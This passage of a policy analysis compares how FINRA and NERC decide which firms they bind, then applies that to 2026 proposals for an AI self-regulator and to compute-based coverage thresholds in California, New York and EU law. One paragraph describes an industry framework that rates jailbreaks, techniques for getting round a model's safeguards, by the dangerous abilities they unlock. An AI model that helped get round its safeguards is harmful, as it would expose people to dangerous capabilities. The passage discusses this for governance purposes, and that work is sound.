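
The method works only where outsiders need something that members control, because it cannot stop outsiders from dealing with each other. It also covers only firms that the law requires to register, so members may deal freely with any others. An overly generous exemption would therefore do as much damage here as Rule 15b9-1 did among brokers. A private body that ordered its members to boycott competitors without a statute authorizing the boycott would also risk an antitrust suit.

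A legislature can use both methods together. The law would forbid firms to do business without belonging to the SRO, and the SRO's rules would forbid members to help nonmembers do business.

### Writing the requirement

Section 15(b)(8) requires any firm that trades securities away from its own exchanges to join, whatever kind of company it is. Rule 15b9-1 exempted firms based on what kind of company they were, and one condition was having no customers. That condition made sense if the aim was to protect customers from dishonest brokers. But a firm with no customers can still manipulate a market, and everyone else who trades in that market bears the loss.

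A law on AI could make the same mistake if it covered only companies that sell access to their models. A developer that trained a powerful model and used it only in-house would have no customers either, but thieves could still steal the model and employees could still misuse it. If the law is meant to prevent those harms, it should require every company that trains or runs such a model to join, whether or not the company sells anything.

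The $1,000 limit looked extremely strict, but the exclusion for proprietary trading made it almost meaningless. A drafter can catch this kind of error by working out the largest firm that could qualify for an exemption. After 1976, a firm of any size could qualify under Rule 15b9-1. If the SEC had also capped the value of a firm's outside trading, even at a billion dollars a month, floor traders could have kept their exemption and the firm with $222 billion would have lost it.

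Someone also has to notice when firms use an exemption for more than it was meant to cover. Congress had allowed the SEC to attach conditions to exemptions, so the SEC could have required exempt firms to report their outside trading every year. Members' reports are a poor substitute because they omit trades between exempt firms.

An expiry date on exemptions would also help. The old exemption stayed in force for the more than nine years between the SEC's first proposal to narrow Rule 15b9-1 and the deadline for compliance. If it had lapsed every five years unless the SEC renewed it, the exempt firms would have had to make the case for keeping it, and delay by the SEC would have ended it. An agency might still renew an exemption out of habit, so the drafter should require the agency to publish how many firms rely on it and how much business they do. Firms that lose an exemption also need time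 to join. Congress gave brokers six months in 1983, and the SEC gave trading firms a year in 2023.

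## Registering firms without making them members: the electric grid

Unlike brokers, power companies don't have to join their industry's enforcer, NERC, but they must obey its standards either way, so they have little reason to argue about joining. They argue instead about whether they belong on NERC's list of regulated companies, and in what capacity, because each capacity has its own duties.

### What Section 215 requires

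Congress added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act in August 2005, according to the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* (2014), two years after a blackout across parts of the northeastern United States and Canada. Its main provision requires all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system to follow NERC's reliability standards once FERC has approved them. The bulk power system is the network of power plants and high-voltage lines that moves electricity over long distances. The requirement covers federal agencies, states and cooperatives as well as private companies.

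The first 83 standards took effect in June 2007. They cover tasks such as training operators, trimming trees near power lines and setting safety equipment correctly. NERC leaves much of the daily enforcement to regional entities, each covering one part of the country. NERC can fine a company that breaks a standard, subject to FERC's review, and the Federal Power Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million a day.

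### How a company gets onto the registry

The word "users", read literally, could include every factory that draws power from a high-voltage line. NERC narrows the group with registry criteria that FERC has to approve, and the regional entities apply those criteria.

NERC's *Statement of Compliance Registry Criteria* (2012) obliges the enforcers, NERC and the regional entities, to identify and register every company that qualifies. A company can also come forward on its own. The *Organization Registration Procedure* of ReliabilityFirst, the regional entity for much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, requires companies registering as generator owners or operators to submit a form verifying their equipment.

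The regional entity then classifies the company by the functions it performs. A transmission owner owns and maintains high-voltage lines or substations, and a transmission operator runs them. A distribution provider supplies the wires between the transmission system and the final customer. One company can perform several functions. Each standard applies only to certain functions, so a company's functions determine which standards it must follow.

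In 2008 the criteria also set size thresholds, covering transmission equipment of 100 kilovolts (kV) or more and companies that served a peak demand above 25 megawatts directly from the high-voltage system. A regional entity could leave out a company that met these thresholds if it could show NERC that the company had no material effect on the grid. It could also register a smaller company that did have a material effect, or a whole class of companies that had one only in combination.

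Finally, the company receives notice of its listing. Under procedures that NERC (2012) proposed, it must comply from then on, unless it has agreed an earlier date with the regional entity. It may challenge the listing before a committee of NERC's board, which must give written reasons for its decision. The company then has 21 days to appeal, and in the United States the appeal goes to FERC.

### Power plants that own their connecting lines

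Some of the hardest disputes have been over the line that joins a power plant to the rest of the grid. New Harquahala Generating Company owned a 1,092-megawatt plant in Arizona and the 26-mile, 500 kV line that carried its power to the Hassayampa substation. The company was already registered as a generator owner and operator, but the regional entity for the West also registered it as a transmission owner and operator because of the line.

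The company's objections appear in FERC's *Order Denying Appeal of Electric Reliability Organization Compliance Registry Determination* (2008). NERC's criteria covered "integrated" transmission equipment, and the company argued that a line serving only its own plant was not integrated with the network. If the line failed, it said, the company would lose sales and nobody else would suffer. It also said that training transmission operators to NERC's standards would cost it more than $1 million at first and a similar amount every year, and that some standards might require it, as transmission operator, to give orders to itself as generator operator.

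NERC replied that trouble on such a line could spread. Devices called relays detect a short circuit, and circuit breakers disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. If the relays at the two ends are not coordinated, equipment farther away has to respond, and the delay can knock out other power plants. Hassayampa was about a mile and a half from Palo Verde, the country's largest nuclear plant. In 2003 a switching error on another plant's connecting line had shut down one of Palo Verde's reactors. In 2004 a fault on a nearby line, followed by a failure in the protection equipment, had shut down all three.

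The company pointed out that lightning had struck its line in 2006, on the area's day of highest demand, without wider harm. The safety equipment worked that day, so the example does little to answer NERC's worry that equipment might fail or that operators might use it badly.

In May 2008 FERC upheld the registration. It declined to decide what "integrated" meant and relied instead on NERC's power to register anyone whose equipment was material to the grid. This let FERC address a hazard without settling the dispute over wording, but a company could not tell from the criteria alone whether it would have to register. FERC told NERC and the company to negotiate which transmission standards would apply, and gave NERC 60 days to file a list.

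Harquahala also complained that NERC had singled it out, since few other plants with similar lines had to register because of them. The year before, FERC had reversed NERC in a case about three electricity retailers because different regional entities had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. FERC found no such disagreement in Harquahala's case, and added that its decision did not require every owner of a connecting line to register.

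Two wind farms soon raised the issue again. Cedar Creek had a 230 kV line to a Colorado utility, and Milford had a 345 kV line to a switchyard where it had to coordinate with the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. FERC upheld both registrations in June 2011 and defended them that November in its *Order Denying Rehearing and Partially Granting Clarification* (2011).

Both companies relied on engineering studies that had found no harm to the grid, but the studies did not examine the effects of badly coordinated relays or switching errors. Cedar Creek argued that the utility could always disconnect the line from its end. FERC answered that the relays at both ends had to work together, and that no evidence showed that anyone but Cedar Creek controlled the breakers at the wind farm.

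Milford asked why it needed certified operators on duty 24 hours a day for breakers it seldom used. FERC replied that whether a standard applies does not depend on how often it is needed. This is a fair answer if one rare mistake could cause a blackout, but it does not show that Milford had to employ the operators itself. FERC accepted that point, saying Milford could avoid the cost by letting the Los Angeles department's certified operators direct its switching.

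NERC's original decisions would have applied every transmission standard to the wind farms, but FERC required only a small subset, which the parties could add to by negotiation. Other generators still could not tell which standards they would have to follow. In 2009 a working group at NERC had recommended that a generator not count as a transmission operator merely because of its connecting line, but that it follow a few extra standards for that line. FERC left that proposal to NERC's ordinary process for writing standards. FERC later addressed the subject in a general rulemaking, *Generator Requirements at the Transmission Interface*.

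### A landlord that blamed its tenant

The Department of Energy's Portsmouth site in Ohio was built to enrich uranium and once used about 2,000 megawatts. By 2008 it needed only about 45, but some 450 megawatts bound elsewhere flowed through its two 345 kV switchyards. ReliabilityFirst told the department in August 2007 that it was on the registry.

The department objected that it had leased the site to USEC, which ran and maintained the switchyards. It also cited a 1976 study to show that the switchyards posed no danger to the grid. FERC rejected both arguments in July 2008 in its *Order on Appeal of Electric Reliability Organization Compliance Registry Determination*. The study described the grid as it had been 32 years earlier. The lease excerpt the department produced required USEC to keep the site in good condition and make repairs, but did not clearly transfer the duty to meet reliability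 standards. NERC's rules allowed such a transfer only by written agreement, and USEC had told ReliabilityFirst that it had never agreed to one.

This default rule is useful wherever one company owns equipment and another runs it, because each could otherwise say that the other was responsible. NERC can hold the owner to the duty until another company accepts it in writing, so the owner has a reason to settle in the lease who has the duty.

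The department did better on another listing. NERC had also registered it as a load-serving entity, a company that obtains electricity for its end-use customers. The department said it had no customers and was just buying power for its own site. FERC was unsure and told NERC to look again. NERC then argued that the department's contractors were customers, as was the Ohio National Guard, which had a repair shop on the site.

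FERC's *Order Granting Appeal of Electric Reliability Organization Compliance Registry Determination* (2012) ended this part of the dispute in the department's favor. The contractors used the electricity to do the government's work, and any payments for it only divided the bill. FERC thought the utility selling power to the site should be registered instead, and gave NERC 90 days to register it or explain why not. The decision came more than four and a half years after the department's first notice.

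Other companies and agencies have also appealed with some success. FERC's *Order Remanding Proceeding to Electric Reliability Organization* (February 2008) made NERC reconsider its registration of the Southeastern Power Administration, a federal agency. A Louisiana electric cooperative won its appeal in 2013, according to NERC. Outside appeals therefore do check the enforcer, but slowly.

### Agencies that must comply but cannot be fined

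Portsmouth's owner was a federal agency, and so was the Southwestern Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams. NERC fined Southwestern $19,500 for breaking reliability standards. Southwestern admitted the violations and agreed that the standards bound it, but argued that nobody could fine the federal government without clear permission from Congress.

FERC thought Section 215 allowed it to fine the federal government, because one part includes the United States among the "users, owners and operators" who must comply, and another allows penalties against "a user or owner or operator". The D.C. Circuit threw out the penalty. Judge Srinivasan (2014), in *Southwestern Power Administration, et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, explained that the definition in the first part did not clearly carry over to the second, and that a law has to be unambiguous before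 it exposes the government to a fine.

FERC could still audit a federal agency or order it to comply. But the ruling affected the settlements that followed a 2011 blackout in the Southwest. The Western Area Power Administration, another federal agency, settled without paying a penalty, while Southern California Edison paid $650,000, as National Law Review's *FERC Approves Fourth Settlement* reports. A legislature that wants an enforcer to be able to fine public bodies should name them in both the penalty clause and the clause that says who must comply.

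### Moving the line for solar, wind and batteries

NERC's older registration criteria for power plants reflected a grid of large generators. They covered any generating unit above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of capacity close to megawatts) and any plant above 75 MVA in total, provided the unit or plant was connected at 100 kV or more. A solar farm feeds the grid through many electronic devices called inverters, each far smaller than 20 MVA, so in practice it had to register only if the whole plant exceeded 75 MVA.

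That left out many plants that could together affect the grid. Inverters with similar settings can react alike to a disturbance, so a fault that would trip one small solar farm may trip several at once.

NERC therefore proposed a new category, Category 2, for solar, wind and battery plants that use inverters and fall outside the older definition. It covers plants with a combined capacity of at least 20 MVA that connect at 60 kV or more. By August 2026, Texas RE (2026), the regional entity for most of Texas, had included the category in its guide to who must register.

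Suppose a solar plant has ten inverters of 3 MVA each and connects to the grid at 69 kV. It would have met none of the older criteria, because no unit exceeds 20 MVA, the 30 MVA total is below 75 MVA, and 69 kV is below 100 kV. It now falls under Category 2 because its total is above 20 MVA and its voltage is above 60 kV, so its owner and operator have to register. The table compares it with some other plants.

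| Plant | Older criteria | With Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MVA solar plant at 69 kV | Outside | Inside |
| 30 MVA solar plant at 115 kV | Outside | Inside |
| 15 MVA solar plant at 69 kV | Outside | Outside |
| Two 15 MVA solar plants sharing one 69 kV connection | Outside | Both inside |
| 30 MVA gas turbine at 69 kV | Outside | Outside |
| 30 MVA gas turbine at 115 kV | Inside | Inside |

Category 2 covers the two plants that share a connection because it includes any plant that contributes to a combined 20 MVA. Without that rule, a developer could split a 30 MVA project between two companies and keep both off the registry. A developer could still build separate 19 MVA plants with separate connections, though the extra connections might cost more than complying.

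The gas turbine at 69 kV does not have to register, even though it is as large as the solar plant above it, because Category 2 addresses a problem with inverters. A regional entity can still register a particular gas plant that proves material to the grid.

### Registering data centers

Data centers use the grid without generating power for it, and NERC's older functions fit them badly. Under the Portsmouth ruling, a data center that buys 500 megawatts for its own servers is a customer, as the Energy Department was, so its purchases alone would not have made it a load-serving entity.

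In April 2026 NERC published draft criteria for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) describes a threshold of 20 megawatts of computing demand at a connection of 60 kV or more. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) instead describes a total demand of 20 megawatts that includes more than one megawatt of computing equipment. A steel mill that uses 200 megawatts and has a two-megawatt server room would qualify under the second description but not the first.

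The National Law Review reports that in July FERC directed NERC to write standards for large computing loads and set criteria for registering them. In August Texas RE was applying the existing criteria to large loads while it waited for the new ones. A data center that owns a high-voltage substation, for instance, might already qualify as a transmission owner, as the Portsmouth site did.

On October 21, 2026, NERC asked FERC to approve two new functions, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator, according to the Troutman Energy Report. They cannot take effect in the United States until FERC approves them. Where one company owns a data center and another runs it, having both functions should help prevent either company from avoiding registration by pointing to the other. The functions concern a data center's effect on the electricity supply, so they would give NERC no authority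 over the AI models that companies train there.

### Choosing between registration and membership

Registration avoids some problems of compulsory membership. The enforcer cannot keep a rival out of business by refusing to admit it, and can impose a few duties on a company that has little else to do with the enforcer. Milford had to follow some transmission standards because of the equipment at its end of one line. Making Milford join an association of transmission companies for that reason would have been excessive.

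This approach leads to more disputes over which companies belong on the list. Brokers also dispute the limits of their membership rule, as the long fight over Rule 15b9-1 showed. But a firm usually knows whether it is trading securities, whereas engineers may take years to agree on whether a power line is material to the grid. Clear numerical thresholds reduce these disputes, but the power to register smaller companies that matter brings some of them back. An enforcer probably needs that power, because no threshold will catch every dangerous case. The enforcer should have to explain each use of the power, and a general rule should follow once the same question has come up several times.

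Registration also leaves more of the work of finding firms to the enforcer. If NERC's procedures start a company's duties when it receives a notice, a company that NERC overlooks has longer before it must comply, whereas a broker that should have joined FINRA breaks the law with its first trade. This is tolerable for the grid because power plants and transmission lines are hard to hide. In an industry whose equipment is less visible, the law should require firms to report themselves when they cross the threshold, and punish those that don't.

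Having duties without a vote is less unfair at NERC than it might be elsewhere, because membership is free. Outsiders can also comment on proposals, and NERC worked with the Solar Energy Industries Association, a trade group, on the rules for solar plants. In *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, the law firm Steptoe urged data center companies to help draft the rules that would bind them. A small company may not have the staff to do this, however. If the registry were run by a body that charged high dues or restricted admission, that company's only voice would be an appeal to the supervising agency.

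A registry can also adapt without a new statute if the original law is broad enough. Congress wrote "users, owners and operators" in 2005, so NERC could later propose to add small solar plants and then data centers by changing its criteria. NERC went from its first draft on data centers to requesting FERC's approval in less than seven months. That breadth also gives the enforcer a lot of discretion, so the supervising agency has to approve the criteria as well as hear appeals from the companies they cover.

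## Whom the 2026 plans for an AI self-regulator would bind

Most of the 2026 plans for an AI enforcer were modeled on FINRA, but they differ on whether to copy the law that forbids brokers to trade unless they belong to FINRA. Under some plans, Congress would pass a similar law for AI developers. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September, would bind only companies that consented.

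### Starting from the Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing voluntary body. Its *Membership* page lists those four companies along with Amazon and Meta. Much of the Forum's work is technical. In late 2026, for instance, it published a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the method scores a jailbreak by the dangerous abilities it unlocks and by how easily people can find and use it. The announcement quotes executives from every listed member except Meta, though that does not show Meta has left. The scores can help a company decide which weakness to fix first, but the Forum has no legal power to make the company fix it.

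In April, Thomas proposed turning the Forum into an SRO. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company that met tests based on measures such as computing power, revenue or research spending to join. The agency would then recognize the Forum as the SRO. Each member would have a seat on the board. The SRO could fine a lab that broke the rules, suspend its model or, in an extreme case, bar the lab from operating.

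The Forum would first have to change how it admits members. It looks for companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that have "a proven commitment to AI safety and security". These criteria suit a group that shares technical knowledge, but an enforcer most needs to reach developers that lack such a commitment.

If Congress made membership compulsory and the Forum kept its criteria, the Forum's members could shut down a competitor by refusing to admit it. If the law instead exempted any developer that the Forum rejected, the most careless developer might be the only one free of the rules. An AI supervisor would therefore need the power to order the Forum to admit an applicant, as the SEC can order an SRO to do, or the statute could give every developer above the coverage threshold a right to join.

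### The June frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June. Google's was the closest to FINRA, with a proposed body called a FARO. According to Thomas, Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept the results of other countries' tests. A Canadian developer would then answer to a Canadian tester and would not need to join an American body. American users, however, would rely on Canada to test as strictly as the United States did.

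OpenAI's blueprint relied more on government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop the states from regulating separately. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Federal duties of this kind would apply to developers whether or not they joined an industry body, much as NERC's standards apply to power companies.

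Anthropic's white paper proposes using a combination of financial measures, rather than the computing power behind each model, to decide which companies to regulate. The choice matters most for a small company with a powerful model.

None of these frameworks could bind a developer unless Congress acted. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in the week that OpenAI published its blueprint. But Duball reports that Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September and that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

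### Volunteers first, compulsion later

On July 14, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the next proposal, Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first, and submission would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Hassabis told the news site Axios that the body should be running before the end of the year.

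Starting with volunteers lets the body find out whether its tests work before the law bars a model from the market for failing them, but it also rewards developers for delaying. In the example of the five developers, a last holdout that released two models during a one-year voluntary stage would gain $800 million and could then begin submitting its models on the same day as everyone else. A short voluntary stage with a fixed end date would limit this gain.

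Requiring firms to join when they deploy a model could also miss models that a developer uses only in-house, just as a law covering only sellers would. Thomas's July plan avoids this by requiring safety evaluations for those models too.

Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. The administration had recently used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model, which gave it a reason to look for a more orderly system.

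Thomas points out that the SEC has more experience with SROs than any other agency, but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Putting an AI body under the SEC also would not oblige any developer to join it, because no law like the 1983 rule for brokers covers AI developers.

### Firms that must obey and firms that vote

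By the end of July, Thomas had a more detailed plan that separated the duty to follow the SRO's rules from the right to help write them. Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic steps) would be a member, a threshold that few models on the market then reached. Other companies would have duties under the rules but no vote on them.

| Company | What it must do | Vote in the SRO |
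|---|---|---|
| American frontier developer | Follow the SRO's rules | Yes |
| Foreign developer that keeps its model's parameters private | Meet the SRO's rules before American companies may offer the model | No |
| American company that deploys an open-weight model | Follow the supervising agency's rules | No |
| Cloud provider | Refuse to offer foreign models that the SRO has not certified | No |

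The SRO would be funded by a charge on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. A foreign developer that rented American computers would therefore help fund the SRO without having a vote in it. In April, Thomas had proposed that the AI labs pay fees directly. The newer arrangement draws on more companies, so the SRO would be less vulnerable if one large developer threatened to withhold its money.

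Thomas gives two reasons for denying foreign developers a vote. Foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for models used in the United States. Foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. The clearance argument is a good reason to keep foreign employees away from secret tests of a model's ability to design weapons, but a weaker reason to deny a developer from an allied country, such as Canada's Cohere, a vote on how companies should report accidents.

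Companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the supervising agency instead of the SRO, so developers selling access to their own models would not write the rules for free alternatives. Thomas also gives the agency control of the coverage threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

The agency could require a new company below the threshold to join if its owners had plainly structured it to evade the rules. NERC has similar authority over small power companies that could affect the grid. But Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a developer might reasonably fear that the agency would single it out for political reasons. Thomas would let developers appeal enforcement decisions to a federal court, and the law should also let them appeal a decision that requires them to join.

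American members would not have equal influence either. Thomas's April plan gave each of them a seat on the board, but under the July plan they would elect a smaller number of industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber those by two or three. With a dozen developers, a seat for each would require at least 14 independent governors, making a board of 26, while FINRA has 22 governors for more than 3,000 firms.

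Elections keep the board to a workable size, but a developer could be required to join and still see none of its chosen candidates elected. If a simple majority filled every seat, seven allied developers out of 12 could choose all the industry governors. A voting method that reserved some seats for the minority would make compulsory membership easier for the other five to accept.

Thomas accepts that the full plan needs a statute. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust suits. Developers that joined could influence the first rules, but those that didn't would remain free to ignore them.

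### A standards authority without a government

The White House had drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

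The three companies went ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, certify auditors and spell out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. Stan notes that the plan did not set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

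SAFA's sponsors had not settled who could join. 李 reports that they did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA might apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would decide what counted as capable enough, whereas Thomas's plan would leave that decision to a government agency.

It is unclear what applying the standards to Meta would mean. SAFA could announce that a new Meta model was above its threshold and ask Meta to have it tested. If Meta refused, SAFA could publicize the refusal, and some customers might avoid the model. Meta could still release it, since it would not have broken a law or a promise to SAFA.

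SAFA could test an open-weight model without anyone's permission by downloading its parameters after release. But by then others could have downloaded them too, and no one could recall those copies if the model did badly. To test such a model in time, SAFA would need the developer's cooperation before release.

The sponsors were also debating whether SAFA should do its own testing or leave that to CAISI, though some thought CAISI lacked the resources. CAISI has one advantage in coverage because it already assesses the abilities of models from rival countries, whose developers are unlikely to join SAFA.

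The White House commitment on audits and internal controls followed on September 29, days after the news about SAFA. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It calls for a committee of each company's board to review reports on the company's controls. The accord and the two industry bodies involve different companies:

| Company | Listed by the Forum | Planning SAFA | Signed the accord |
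|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column, and all eight companies are American. A foreign developer could therefore stay outside all three arrangements without breaking any promise.

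### The plans compared

Thomas complained in July that the other proposals said little about how an SRO would work, and enforcement was the least developed part. The proposals broadly agreed that models should meet certain standards before deployment, but did not explain who would check the models or what would happen to a developer that refused to comply.

| Plan | Legal force | Members | Foreign and open-weight developers | Penalty for refusing |
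|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, July | Statute | American frontier developers | Foreign models must comply; deployers answer for open-weight ones | Suspension of the model or a large fine |
| Google's FARO | Federal supervision on FINRA's pattern | Little detail | Foreign models must comply; countries later accept each other's tests | Not described |
| Hassabis | Voluntary, then a condition of deployment | Little detail | Foreign models must comply | None at first, then no deployment in the United States |
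| SAFA | None | Undecided | Many open-source developers outside the first round | None announced |
| White House accord | None | Six American signatories | No foreign signatories | None |

The plans with the widest reach all need government action that had not happened by the end of September. Companies could go ahead with SAFA and the accord because neither needed a statute, but without one, neither can do anything about a developer that refuses to take part.

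### Who might stay outside

Meta is the most obvious candidate. Zuckerberg opposed the regulator that the White House was considering, then signed the accord and called it "a start". These positions are compatible because the accord lets Meta run its own controls and choose how to respond to an audit, whereas a standing body could write new rules that Meta disliked. Meta's membership of the Forum is weak evidence that it would join SAFA, since the Forum asks for cooperation on research and cannot delay a model.

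Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-source developers, who might have trouble helping to set its standards. The sponsors plan to leave these developers out of the first round of evaluations. This would save the developers work, but SAFA may settle its methods during that round, and those who join later would have to accept them. SAFA could give them a vote on its standards from the start, before it evaluates their models.

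Huang's opposition is a different problem, because Nvidia mainly sells chips to AI developers rather than competing with them. An SRO might have little need for Nvidia as a member. But Huang and Zuckerberg helped stop the White House plan, so a company that an SRO would barely regulate can still keep it from getting legal power over others. Huang expressed doubts about new AI regulation in general. Nvidia would also have a commercial reason to dislike Thomas's charge on computing power, which could reduce demand for its chips.

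It is unclear why xAI was outside the Forum in April. The company may not have wanted to join, or the Forum, which chooses members partly by their safety record, may not have wanted to admit it. A lab that was turned away might join SAFA if its admission rules were more open than the Forum's, but a lab that stayed out by choice would need an inducement or a law. xAI's signature on the accord shows only that it will accept some unenforced commitments when its main rivals accept them too.

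Amazon and Microsoft neither signed the accord nor appear among SAFA's sponsors, but that is not evidence that they oppose either. Both belong to the Forum, and SAFA had not yet decided who could join. Cohere's chief executive gave a clearer sign of the company's position by complaining about a cartel.

### Whether FINRA is the right model

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that an AI version of FINRA is unnecessary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, though none of them sponsored SAFA. But they may have signed partly because breaking it has so few consequences, and a stricter version might attract fewer signatures.

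Other critics think self-regulation is too weak. Bill Gates has called it insufficient for AI, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation to change the race among developers, as Duball reports. Thomas would reply that an SRO with compulsory membership and a government supervisor is itself regulation. That reply works for Thomas's own plan but not for SAFA, which has neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by creating a new organization, which may not solve the problem.

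The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, is less absolute, arguing that whether a FINRA-style regulator works will depend on how it is designed. The design would have to differ partly because an AI SRO might have a dozen members, each with far more political influence than an ordinary broker. Thomas answers that a board with strong independent members can limit their power and that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000. A small membership does make monitoring easier, but one missing developer would also leave a much larger gap than one missing broker.

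FINRA's reach is also hard to copy because it depends on securities trades having two sides. Thomas notes that FINRA's rules govern at least one side of virtually every trade in the country. When an outsider trades with a member, the member keeps records and may have to report the deal. A developer with its own computers can train and release a model without dealing with any other developer, so the members of an AI SRO might learn of it only when the public did. A law could give cloud providers or companies that resell access to models a role similar to that of the FINRA member, but this would cover only developers that use them.

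Congress could also give the job to a government agency. Thomas concedes that Congress could let an agency charge the industry fees, pay engineers $1 million a year and write rules faster than usual, but doubts that it ever would, because it has not given any regulator all of these freedoms. The objection is convincing on pay and speed, but an SRO would have no advantage in coverage, since an agency can regulate every developer its statute covers without asking any of them to join.

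## Setting the coverage line for AI developers and closing the ways around it

Congress has to say which AI developers the law covers, whether an SRO or an agency enforces it. California, New York and the European Union have each set a coverage threshold based mainly on training compute, the amount of arithmetic it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. But a model can be dangerous without reaching the threshold, and developers have several ways to stay below it. A drafter can close most of these loopholes by covering companies as well as models.

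### The lines in current law

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer, and must publish basic information about each frontier model it deploys and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

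A 2026 amendment gave New York's RAISE Act the same two numbers. The original act also required a model's computing costs to exceed $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the original identified large developers by compute instead of revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on March 27 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

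The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This is a form of statutory registration. Both large and smaller frontier developers must report safety incidents, but the clause that lets the attorney general seek penalties for failing to report names only large ones. The Southwestern Power Administration escaped its fine because of a similar gap between duty and penalty.

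The European Union's line is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", so the developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must comply while the Commission decides, and cannot cite safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its abilities or impact are equivalent. A company that modifies another firm's model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

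The EU did not move its 10^25 line in 2026, though reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the line among that summer's amendments to the act. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of models above the line.

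### Calculating a model's training compute

The Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation for large language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is almost ten times the EU's line but 4 percent below California's and New York's.

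The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training rewards its successes. If this takes another 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. Both states' laws count reinforcement learning, so the model is over the line in both.

A rule that counted only the initial training would miss this model. A rule that counted only the arithmetic that adjusts parameters might miss it too, because reinforcement learning can use most of its compute to generate attempts. If three quarters of that compute went to attempts, the second rule would count 9.85 × 10^25 in total, still under the line. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer later discards the data.

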